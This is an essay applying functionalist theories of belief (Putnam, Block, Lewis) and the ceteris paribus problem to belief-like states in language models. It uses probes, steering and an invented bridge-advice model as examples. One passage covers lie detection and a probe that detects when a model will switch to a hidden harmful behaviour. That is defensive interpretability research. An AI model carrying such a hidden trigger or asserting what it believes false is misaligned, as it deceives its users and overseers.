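# Functional definitions of belief-like states in neural networks and the ceteris paribus problem

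## Beliefs, neural networks and the tools for looking inside them

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causes, the other states it combines with, and the behaviour it leads to. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that rain tends to cause in people who can see it, and that tends to make them take umbrellas when they go out if they want to stay dry. This description doesn't mention brains. Philosophers worked out the view in detail in the last third of the twentieth century, mostly with people and animals in mind. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now rely on a version of it, often without using the name. They find a pattern inside a network that differs between true and false sentences, and if changing the pattern changes the output, they conclude that they have found something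 the network believes.

Functional definitions describe what a belief tends to do, and the tendency has exceptions. People who believe that it is raining sometimes leave their umbrellas at home because they are late, like getting wet, or have lent the umbrella to someone. The generalizations hold only *ceteris paribus*, other things being equal, so a definition has to specify which other things. Everyone has a rough idea of what ordinary circumstances are for people, but this is much less clear for a network, and whether the network counts as believing anything can depend on which circumstances are chosen.

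### Attitudes to propositions

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do, to cover anything a person takes to be the case. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, which a person may hold without ever thinking about it.

The owner takes a proposition to be the case. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. One person may believe that the bridge is open, another may want it to be open, and a third may suppose that it is open in order to work out how long the drive would take. Some attitudes come in degrees. A person who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has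 what philosophers call a credence of 0.25 in the proposition that it will rain.

Belief and desire play different roles in producing action, and both are needed. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she lacked either state, she would stay on the sofa. For the same reason, no belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes it will rain, but enjoys singing in the rain, doesn't take his coat.

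According to the most widely held theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This definition too includes the phrase "all else being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but cannot face going to the shop. She still wants the mango, since she would get one if it were less trouble.

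Philosophers often call this contrast a difference in "direction of fit". If Ana believes that the bridge is open and it is closed, her belief is wrong and should change. If she wants the bridge to be open and it is closed, nothing is wrong with her desire, and it is the bridge that fails to match. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that desires can also be correct or incorrect because they represent how good or bad an option is. On this view, only the intentions they lead to, and the raw urge to act that comes with them, aim at changing the world.

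To understand an AI system, its attitude toward a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Knowing which concepts are active inside the system would not be enough to tell these cases apart, or even to distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

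Chalmers also suggests a way to avoid the worry that only things with minds can believe or want. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and we can say so without claiming it has a mind. Similarly, a *belief-like state* is an internal state that plays enough of the role of a belief to be a candidate for one, whether or not it is one.

### Roles and realizers

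A heart is whatever circulates the blood. In a person it is a muscle with four chambers, in a fish a muscle with two, and in some patients waiting for a transplant a plastic and metal pump. Circulating the blood is the heart's role, and the muscle or pump that fills that role in a particular body is its *realizer*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses hearts and eyes to make the same point about minds, that very different physical structures could all be memories or thoughts, so long as they do the right job.

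The *functional role* of a mental state is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, outputs and other internal states. Its *realizer* is whatever plays that role, which might be a kind of activity in nerve cells or a set of numbers in a computer. Functionalists disagree about whether a word like "pain" names the property of having some state or other that plays the role, or the state that actually plays it. The difference affects what a researcher can claim to have found. Looking inside a network can reveal at most a realizer, and inspecting that realizer in isolation can't establish that it plays the role of belief.

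Something can also keep its role despite failing badly at it. A heart in cardiac arrest is still a heart, even though it circulates no blood.

### From text to the next token

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most well-known language models are *transformers*, a neural network design from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain this prediction process.

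The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of layers, and each layer does two things. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" picks up something from "New". Then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. If *h* stands for the lists as they enter a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

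*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*).

The plus signs mean that each step adds to the existing lists, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless a later step cancels it.

After the last layer, the program takes the list at the final position, here the one for "in", and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

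An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input, so activations change with every prompt. The *weights*, the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs do, stay fixed after training. Chalmers uses this difference to say where a network would have two kinds of belief. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and a network would hold a standing belief like that in its weights. A currently active judgment would show up in its activations.

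Training sets the weights. In the first phase, the training program gives the network the beginning of a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. A second phase, fine-tuning, often uses people's ratings of answers to make highly rated ones more likely. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs the network received during training and how often each kind occurred.

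None of this rewards truth as such. Herrmann and Levinstein still think it is a mistake to infer, as some critics do, that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people still came to track the truth about a fair number of things because doing so helped. A network might likewise track truth because it helps with prediction, though whether any network does is an empirical question.

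### Reading and changing activations

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a *direction* is an arrow in that space. Researchers measure how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *v* by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, which is written *v · h*. A *feature* is a property of activations, often a direction, that researchers take to stand for something, such as the colour blue or the plural. They look for directions because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things.

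*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more strictly than common usage does. To count as a feature, a structure in the network must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the network handles that concept. The survey also lists cases in which networks represent things along curves and other shapes, so describing representations as directions is a useful approximation with known exceptions.

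A *probe* is a separate, usually simple, model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, researchers run many true and false sentences through the network, save the activations *h*, and fit a direction *w* and a number *b* so that *w · h + b* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. The probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether the person in the scanner believes a claim. If true and false statements separate along some direction, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

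A successful probe shows that the information is there. It does not show that the network does anything with it. Barez and colleagues warn that an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing which no later step ever uses, and that a probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the property. To find out more, researchers turn to *interventions*, deliberate changes to an activation made to see what changes downstream. There are three common ones:

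- *Ablation* removes something. To delete whatever lies along *w*, for instance, one subtracts that component from *h* and lets the computation carry on.
- *Patching* replaces an activation, or part of it, with the corresponding one from a run on a different input.
- *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets how hard the push is.

If the output shifts in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence. But a direction that steers the output as expected on the kind of input researchers used to find it may have no effect, or a different one, on other kinds of input.

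### Is the bridge open?

Suppose a language model gives travel advice for a town on a river. The short route to the hospital crosses a bridge, and the long route follows the ring road. Researchers train a probe on the model's activations and find a direction from which they can read the proposition "the bridge is open". When they steer the activations towards "open", the model sends drivers over the bridge, and when they steer the other way, it sends them by the ring road. Steering also changes the model's answers to questions the researchers did not plan for, such as which route a cyclist should take or when to leave for a noon appointment.

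Pushing along the direction doesn't change the advice when the prompt negates the sentence ("the bridge is not open") or places it in a novel where a character has to cross the river by nightfall.

This model is invented, but real networks have shown similar behavior. Chalmers reports that researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its travel advice changed to match, although the change was fragile and depended on the wording of the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes for truth failed on negated sentences.

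Anyone who counts only ordinary questions about routes will be inclined to say that the model believes the bridge is open when the reading is high, while anyone who counts every prompt will say it doesn't. The reason for saying it does is that the state responds to the right proposition and combines with whatever destination the user has in mind, much as Sydney's belief about the fridge combines with her wanting a beer.

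Whether the state is a belief is harder to decide once the two gaps are considered separately. The story seems a poor reason to deny the belief, since a woman who believes that the real bridge is open doesn't for that reason make a fictional character cross it. It would have been odder if the push had rerouted the character. Negation seems more serious, because someone who believes that the bridge is open has a reason to reject the sentence "the bridge is not open". A state with no bearing on that sentence could be little more than a link between two words and a set of directions. But a defender could reply that a person who is told flatly that the bridge is not open may well drop an earlier belief, and that perhaps the prompt overrode the push in the same way.

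Researchers can accept all the same experimental results and still disagree about whether a network has belief-like states, because the results don't settle the conditions under which a state must function like a belief to count as one. A loose enough choice of conditions would let almost any feature qualify, while requiring all conditions would rule out human beliefs too, since people who are tired, drunk or distracted regularly don't act on what they believe.

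Whether a probe detects a model's beliefs matters for lie detection. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models has to determine what a model believes, not just whether its output is true. If the bridge model tells a driver that the bridge is closed while the probe reads "open", the model may be lying, or the probe may be detecting something unrelated to belief. A detector that only warns of harmful behaviour doesn't need to identify beliefs. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that identified, almost without error, the prompts on which a model would switch to a hidden harmful behaviour, without any evidence about what the model believed.

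Explaining a model's behaviour requires more information than sounding an alarm. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and gives its reasons. The stated reasons might have nothing to do with the recommendation, which could have been based on the candidate's race or gender. Checking this would require knowing which internal states caused the recommendation.

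Another question is whether such a system has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Many philosophers hold that what is good for an individual depends on what that individual wants. On their view, the bridge model would need desires to have interests, and on the theory that Janet and her mango illustrate, desire works only together with belief. Others hold that interests depend on the capacity to feel, in which case no finding about route advice would settle whether the model has interests.

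## Defining belief by its causal role

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that having a mental state might be like being in a certain state of a computer program. He described the program by a *machine table*, which lists, for every combination of internal state and input, what the machine does and which state it goes into next. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) uses a probabilistic version, in which the current state and a full set of sensory inputs determine how likely each next state and each movement is. Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, similar to physicists' discovery of what temperature is, and not as an account of what the word "pain" means.

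In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block explains the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel goes in | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| Dime goes in | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

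In the table, S1 is the state in which a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1. The entry for S2 is of the same kind, and it mentions S1. The table doesn't label S1 "no credit" or S2 "five cents paid", though it is natural to think of them that way. Block suggests thinking of S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel, but adds that no functionalist believes a Coke machine wants anything. The claim functionalists make seriously is about a vastly larger table.

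One can even drop the names of the states. A machine is in S1 if and only if there are two states, P and Q, such that

- in P, a nickel produces nothing and a move to Q, and a dime produces a Coke and no move;
- in Q, a nickel produces a Coke and a move to P, and a dime produces a Coke, a nickel and a move to P;
- and the machine is in P.

*What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) gives a definition of this form for a device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of ones. The definition of S1 for the Coke machine mentions only coins, Cokes and the pattern of moves between states. Its conditions also cover coins that nobody inserts, so a machine that would have taken a dime without giving a Coke is not in S1, even if it only ever receives nickels.

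This improves on behaviourism, the earlier view that a mental state is just a disposition to respond to certain stimuli in certain ways. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice-cream cone as being disposed to take one when it is offered, other things being equal. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, explains why behaviourists weren't entitled to add "other things being equal". To spell that phrase out, they would have to say that the person knows it is an ice-cream cone, doesn't mistake it for a tube of axle grease, and doesn't have a stronger desire to lose weight. These conditions all involve mental states, which behaviourists meant to keep out of their definitions. Functionalists can include them because they define all the states together. This lets them spell out part of the phrase, but it doesn't cover exceptions with other causes, such as a cramp in the arm.

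A drawback of machine tables is that they describe a whole system as being in one state at a time, as with the Coke machine. A driver can believe that the bridge is open, believe that it is Tuesday and want coffee, all at once. If another driver differs only in believing that it is Wednesday, a machine table puts the two in different states and doesn't show that both believe the bridge is open. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most functionalists now use a method that David Lewis developed from an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

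### The Ramsey–Lewis definition

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, worked out the method for scientific theories in general. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, applied it to the mind, introducing it with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, then recounts who went to the attic, who had the lead pipe and who fired through the French windows. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z, but they don't need definitions because the story gives the names their meaning. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. This follows from the story and the facts about Plum, so the listeners don't have to adopt it as an extra hypothesis.

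For a theory, the procedure has four steps.

1. Join all the laws of the theory with "and", so that they form one sentence. If *t*₁ … *tₙ* are the terms that the theory introduces, write the sentence as T[*t*₁ … *tₙ*].
2. Replace each of these terms with a variable, which gives T[*x*₁ … *xₙ*]. Leave every other word as it is.
3. Claim that something satisfies the result: ∃*x*₁ … ∃*xₙ* T[*x*₁ … *xₙ*], where ∃ means "there is". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence.
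4. Define each term as the name of whatever stands in its position when the formula comes out true. So *t*₁ names the first item, *t*₂ the second, and so on.

For the mind, the theory is common-sense psychology, and its laws are platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. Lewis includes only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. He calls the story that a prehistoric genius invented the theory a myth, and claims only that words like "belief" mean what they would mean if the story were true.

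The bridge model, the imaginary language model that gives travel advice, can serve as an example. Take a psychology with just three laws:

1. Messages that the bridge is open tend to cause the belief that the bridge is open.
2. Requests for the fastest way to the hospital tend to cause the desire that the driver get there fast.
3. That belief and that desire together tend to cause the advice to take the bridge.

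Now put *x* for the belief and *y* for the desire. The Ramsey sentence is

There is an *x* and a *y* such that messages that the bridge is open tend to cause *x*, requests for the fastest way to the hospital tend to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause the advice to take the bridge.

The sentence no longer contains the words "belief" and "desire". We can say that a system believes that the bridge is open by adding "and the system is in *x*" inside the brackets, and that it has the desire by adding "and the system is in *y*".

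Laws 1 and 2 are needed to tell the two states apart. Law 3 treats *x* and *y* alike, so any two states that satisfy it still satisfy it when swapped. Lewis holds that a theory's terms name nothing if more than one set of things fits the theory, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose proposal Lewis was revising, would have let the terms name one of the sets without specifying which. On either view, law 3 alone doesn't determine which state is the belief.

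Even with all three laws, the definition is far too easy to satisfy. A programmer could satisfy it with two switches. One turns on when the program receives the phrase "the bridge is open", the other turns on when somebody asks for the fastest way to the hospital, and when both are on the program prints "take the bridge". Block makes the same point about a toy theory of pain, which a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy without feeling anything. Adding more laws would rule out some of these gadgets. For instance, the belief that the bridge is open should tend to drive out the belief that it is closed, and should combine with a noon appointment to affect when the driver sets off. But each new law is also one more that a real believer might fail to obey. Lewis acknowledged this trade-off in 1970, writing that a stronger theory is less likely to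 fit several sets of things and more likely to fit none.

A full theory couldn't list beliefs one by one, since there is no limit to the propositions a person might believe. Lewis therefore treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, just as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. Law 1 becomes the generalization that, for every proposition *p*, messages that *p* tend to make the system believe that *p*. Block adds that a list of separate states would leave out the relations between beliefs, such as the one between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John. On this view, a direction in a network that represents the open bridge is at most a candidate for one belief, while a truth direction that worked for every topic would come closer to being a candidate for belief in general.

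Once a mental state is defined by its causal role, finding the realizer, the state that plays that role, settles what the mental state is. Lewis argues that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so if physiologists discover that a certain neural state plays it, the mental state is that neural state. The 1970 paper gives a version about a machine, which is close to the situation of people who study neural networks. Someone first explains the machine by laws about its states, inputs and outputs, and later gets a complete account of its mechanism. If certain states of the mechanism obey those laws, and no others do, they are the states the laws described.

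Researchers who have a network's weights could calculate everything it does, but they still have to find the states. The condition that no other states obey the laws is also hard to meet in a transformer. Each layer adds to the lists of numbers it receives, so a direction that carries "the bridge is open" at one layer may still carry it at the next, and both may lead to the advice. It seems reasonable to count the whole series as one realizer spread over several layers. A probe at a single layer would then find only part of it.

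### Common sense or science

Lewis took his laws from common sense, whereas the view that Block named *psychofunctionalism* takes them from scientific psychology. Porot and Mandelbaum contrast the two views of belief in *The Science of Belief*. Common-sense functionalists rely on things everyone knows. For example, a person who sees an elephant grazing nearby will believe that there is an elephant there, that elephants can graze in the area, and that they would be hurt if it fell on them. Psychofunctionalists treat such platitudes only as a starting point. People could identify gold by its superficial properties long before chemists discovered what samples of gold have in common, and psychologists might make a similar discovery about belief. They might also find that there are no laws about some familiar state, such as hope, in which case hope would have no place in the science.

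The laws psychologists find can be surprising. Porot and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which male college students took a pill of powdered milk and then wrote essays against allowing controversial speakers on campus, an unpopular position among students at the time. Those who had freely agreed to write the essay often came to agree with its conclusion. But if the experimenters had told them that the pill would cause stress, they changed their minds as rarely as students who had simply been told to write the essay. Apparently the students who expected stress blamed their unease on the pill and had no need to justify what they had written.

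A psychofunctionalist could include in the role of belief that people revise their beliefs to relieve discomfort about what they have freely done, although no platitude of common-sense psychology covers this. The bridge model might take in road reports, combine them with destinations and give sensible advice, and so fit much of common-sense psychology, but have nothing that corresponds to this discomfort. On a strict psychofunctional definition, it would then have no beliefs. A more relaxed psychofunctionalist could reply that the effect is peculiar to human believers. Porot and Mandelbaum expect better models to help theorists argue about which features of belief are core.

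In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a similarly divided verdict about *language agents*, programs that give a language model a written memory and a procedure for making plans. In their main example, agents in a simulated town called Smallville store their observations and goals as English sentences. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Lewis's functionalism counts such agents as believers more or less directly, because the stored sentences are designed to work as the platitudes describe. A psychofunctionalist may deny that the agents have beliefs, since their inner workings are so unlike ours.

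The agents' design does not guarantee that a sentence in the memory file has the right effects. It has them only if the language model that reads the file takes proper account of it, which has to be tested. Recent evidence is favourable to the agents, at least for behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that descriptions in terms of beliefs predict the behaviour of highly capable models well, though they were less useful for early ones. The best candidate for the belief in the Smallville case is a sentence in a file, so a researcher who probed the model would find only the traces the sentence leaves when the model reads it.

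In Block's main argument against psychofunctionalism, humans trade with Martians, read their novels, and find them about as different from us as other people are. Psychologists on both planets then discover that the two kinds of mind work differently throughout. For example, one relies on memory where the other recalculates, or has built in what the other has to learn. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians don't believe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some psychofunctionalists would accept this conclusion and hold that only creatures psychologically like us share our mental states.

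Taking the laws from a psychology of all creatures with minds would avoid the choice, but someone would first have to decide which creatures have minds. Using another theory of mind to decide would make the new one pointless. Block allows that such a science might start from rough intuitions, as genetics and linguistics did, and end up with a family of "belieflike" concepts for different kinds of creature. This may well be the most realistic outcome for neural networks. The question "does it believe?" would then have several answers, depending on which concept is meant.

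### Different realizers and connected states

Martians who believe things would be an example of *multiple realizability*, the possibility that very different physical states play the same role. Putnam argued that if an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, and different physical states underlie their hunger, then hunger is not a type of brain state. He admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same physical basis twice, as it did with the eye, which is almost identical in the two animals although it evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state has a different physical basis in each animal, which would be enough to refute the theory that all mental states are brain states. Block points out that even the Coke machine could run on gears or electronics, or have parts scattered around the world that communicate by radio.

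This is consistent with Lewis's requirement that a theory fit only one set of things, because functionalists apply that requirement within each species or individual. Block compares the state that plays the role of pain to the winning number in a lottery. That number may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another, and nothing about either number itself makes it the winner.

Reordering the internal units of one of a transformer's MLPs, and rearranging the weights to match, moves the numbers inside but leaves every output exactly the same. Two networks can therefore share every functional role even when a given direction is meaningful in only one of them, so researchers have to establish the role separately in each network they study.

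Functional definitions are also *holistic*, in that each state's definition depends on the others. Nobody could define S1 of the Coke machine without mentioning S2. Block illustrates an unwelcome consequence for richer theories with two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If the theory includes this difference, the two pains have different effects and so are different states. The desires to avoid those pains then differ, and so do the beliefs that interact with those desires, until the two people have almost no mental states in common. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning the bridge model to begin its answers with "Certainly" would change all of its beliefs.

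To avoid this, the definition must leave out some facts about how a state behaves. That is easier for a common-sense functionalist, since no platitude depends on the difference between "damn" and "darn", than for someone who wants the definition to follow the best and most detailed science. Block also warns that even if someone finds what all pains have in common, the same approach may not work for beliefs. A theorist would have to say which of a belief's connections make it that belief and which are incidental, and philosophers have long disputed whether that division exists.

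### Inputs and outputs

The Ramsey–Lewis method replaces the mental words in a theory and keeps the words for inputs and outputs. Block calls a theory *liberal* if it attributes mental states to things that have none, and *chauvinist* if it denies them to things that have them. He argues that no choice of input and output words avoids both problems.

If the definition identifies inputs and outputs only by number (input 1, input 2, output 1), anything with the right structure satisfies it. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances so that flows of credit and debt are related to one another as his own sensations, thoughts and movements are. Under the definition, the economy would have the same mental states as the sheik. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy has no mental states, however strangely the sheik distorts it.

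More concrete descriptions of inputs and outputs exclude too much. If inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, no machine can have a mind. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, neither a snake-like creature nor one that communicates through magnetic fields can have a mind. A separate list for each species would cover them all, but it wouldn't explain what they have in common. Block also describes a patient so badly burned that the best way to communicate is by brain waves in Morse code, with an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. The patient's brain has become part of the output device. If functionalists are right that the brain states behind a given thought share no physical description across all possible thinkers, then the outputs share none either.

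Describing the output as an action, such as "punching the offending person", doesn't help, because it brings back the mental vocabulary that the definition was supposed to remove. Block thinks this means functionalists have to show that a suitable vocabulary exists, but he doesn't regard it as a refutation.

Block's best-known example of liberalism is less of a threat to definitions of belief. It is a robot with a crowd of little men in its head, each of whom carries out one square of a machine table that describes a real person. Many people find it hard to accept that this robot feels pain. But he grants that the example casts no doubt on psychofunctional accounts of cognitive states, so the robot might still believe things.

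### A transformer with frozen weights

Once the weights are frozen, a language model's inputs are tokens, and its outputs are either next-token probabilities or the token that the program picks. The states are less obvious. To fit the model into a machine table, one could treat the whole text so far as the state and the next token as the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, texts that are a thousand tokens long, and each would need its own entry. The table would be accurate but useless, because it wouldn't group together the texts after which the model takes the bridge to be open. The Ramsey–Lewis method suits a transformer better because it allows a model to be in many states at once, and these states could be directions in its activations.

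In a machine table, the weights would correspond to the table itself rather than to any state in it, since they determine what every input leads to. Yet a network's standing beliefs would also be stored in the weights. Distinguishing two readings of law 1, that messages that the bridge is open tend to cause the belief that it is, resolves this puzzle. During a conversation, messages can't change the weights, so the law can be true only of activations. During training, text about the bridge does change the weights, and that change can later produce the corresponding activation when somebody asks about a route. A state that plays the role on one reading generally won't play it on the other, so anyone who claims to have found a belief should specify which reading they are using.

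Block's dilemma applies to tokens too. A network handles each token as an entry in a numbered list. If the laws describe inputs only by those numbers, someone could reassign the numbers to different words, turning messages about bridges into messages about cheese, and the same internal states would still satisfy the same laws. For the states to be about bridges, the laws have to describe the input as an English message that the bridge is open. Block could object that this description brings in the mind again, because messages get their meaning only from people with beliefs and intentions.

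Lewis's account of the vocabulary suggests a reply. He lets the definition use any words its audience already understands, and English sentences get their meaning from English speakers, regardless of what, if anything, the model believes. Defining the model's beliefs in terms of those sentences is therefore not circular. The definition is narrower than functionalists originally wanted. It explains what it would be for a language model to believe something, given a community of people who already have beliefs, and it doesn't cover a network that steers a car from camera images. That scope is probably enough for researchers with a question about one language model.

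### Where the laws have to be true

The first two steps of Lewis's method, joining the laws into one sentence and replacing words with variables, can be done whether or not the laws are true. The third step claims that there are states that satisfy the whole sentence. Because "and" connects the laws, this claim is false if even one law fails.

Without the word "tend", law 3 would require the belief and the desire together always to cause the advice to take the bridge. Suppose a driver asks for the fastest way to the hospital and mentions that the bridge is too weak for the truck, and the model correctly recommends the ring road. No pair of states then satisfies the formula, so by the definition the model neither believes that the bridge is open nor wants the driver to get there fast. The definition rules out the desire even though nothing is wrong with law 2. Lewis accepts this connection,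 writing that mental terms "stand or fall together" and name nothing unless common-sense psychology is more or less true. A sensible human driver would also take the truck by the ring road, so under the strict version of law 3 humans would have no beliefs either.

If states must obey the laws to be beliefs, then anyone who says that Ana crossed because she believed the bridge was open is also asserting that such laws hold of her. Lewis counts this as an advantage because it shows how a statement about one person's state of mind can explain an action without mentioning any law. Similarly, anyone who says that a model believes the bridge is open is making a claim about how the model would respond to many prompts that nobody has tried.

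Lewis allows a few of the platitudes to be false, and he gives them the form that a person in certain states who receives certain stimuli "tends with so-and-so probability" to do certain things. Laws taken from science would need similar hedges, since Porot and Mandelbaum point out that every generalization they discuss comes with a *ceteris paribus* clause. But "so-and-so" leaves the probability unspecified, as does "tend" in the three laws about the bridge. To apply the definition to a network, someone has to specify how often the advice must follow from the belief and the desire, and across which prompts to measure this.

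## The objection that psychological laws hold only under normal conditions

Any functional definition of belief must include a law about action. The usual candidate is that someone who wants A and believes that B is the best means to A will try to do B. Law 3 of the bridge model is a narrow version of this law, in which a belief about the bridge and a desire for speed together lead to advice.

Without a qualification this law is false. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, gives a list of cases in which it is likely to fail. The person may believe that B has consequences she hates far more than she wants A, or that she is incapable of doing B. She may get distracted, or suddenly have a severe brain haemorrhage. Rupert leaves the list open. (On Rupert's own account these are only apparent exceptions, because the want pushes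 towards action every time and the trouble lies in how the pushes combine.)

Functionalists could handle the first two cases by adding mental conditions to the law. The haemorrhage is harder, because no belief or desire corresponds to a burst blood vessel. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer made this point about a simpler law, that a person who wants something will take steps to get it. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) reports his view that many microphysical conditions would probably defeat the law without amounting to any recognizable psychological state.

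According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), Donald Davidson distinguished generalizations that scientists can make more precise in their own vocabulary from those that they can improve only by borrowing from another science. He thought that only physics is comprehensive enough for the first kind, and concluded that there are no laws of psychology and none that connect the mental with the physical. Jerry Fodor agreed that psychologists often can't explain exceptions to their generalizations in psychological terms, but he thought that neurologists, biochemists or at worst physicists could. He also thought that a generalization with exceptions can still be informative.

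Fodor's picture fits a trained network better than a brain. The lower-level science of a network is the arithmetic of its weights and activations, and researchers who have the weights know all of it. When the bridge model unexpectedly recommends the ring road, they can in principle trace the recommendation back through every multiplication. But this doesn't give them a list of exceptions in terms of beliefs and desires, which they would need to write a stricter psychological law.

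### Kinds of hedge

A *hedged law* is a generalization said to hold only *ceteris paribus*. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, explains that so many sciences have hedged laws because their generalizations describe the effects of fairly complex mechanisms. These can fail because something they need is missing, something outside interferes, or a later process reverses the result. Printing money tends to cause inflation, but it may not if people hoard the new notes. Dogs generally have four legs, but some have had a leg amputated.

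*Ceteris paribus* covers two requirements. A *comparative* hedge requires other factors to stay the same. For example, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely. The comparison is between situations that differ in alcohol but are alike in every other relevant way, except for what the alcohol itself changes. Researchers can test such a law without listing the other factors, by dividing volunteers at random, giving alcohol to one group, and relying on chance to even out the rest.

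An *exclusive* hedge requires disturbing factors to be absent. A planet's orbit is an ellipse, for example, only if the pull of the other planets is negligible, and holding that pull constant isn't enough. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, points out that many laws of this kind seem to have no instances, since no actual planet is free of such influences. Some laws need both hedges. To say that greater demand raises prices, an economist has to compare markets with the same supply and exclude those where the government controls prices.

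Steering experiments on networks are comparative. Researchers can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without steering, so other things are equal at the start. No psychologist has that much control over a person. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a randomized experiment strongly confirms a law only for the population sampled, and the same caution applies to prompts. When steering changes the advice on ordinary route questions but has no effect on negated sentences, the law about its effect also needs an exclusive hedge.

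Exclusive hedges can be *definite* or *indefinite*. A hedge is definite if someone can state what it excludes. Marc Lange's example is the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. The law fails if somebody is hammering on the ends of the bar or a rigid casing surrounds it, among other cases. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that a physicist can cover all these cases with one condition, that there are no external stresses on the bar. They regard such a hedge as laziness, since one could always write the condition out.

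"Birds can fly" has an indefinite hedge. A list of exceptions that includes penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings still omits birds covered in oil. The law about wanting and believing has the same kind of hedge, because psychologists have no term that covers worse consequences, distraction and haemorrhages the way "external stress" covers hammers and casings.

### Either false or empty

In 1993 Lange presented the difficulty as a dilemma. If the law about action allows no exceptions, one person with a haemorrhage refutes it. If it means that people will try to do B unless something interferes, and the only test for interference is that they didn't try, then it means only that they will try unless they don't. Lange compares this to someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays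 in March", until it's clear that the runner hasn't claimed anything.

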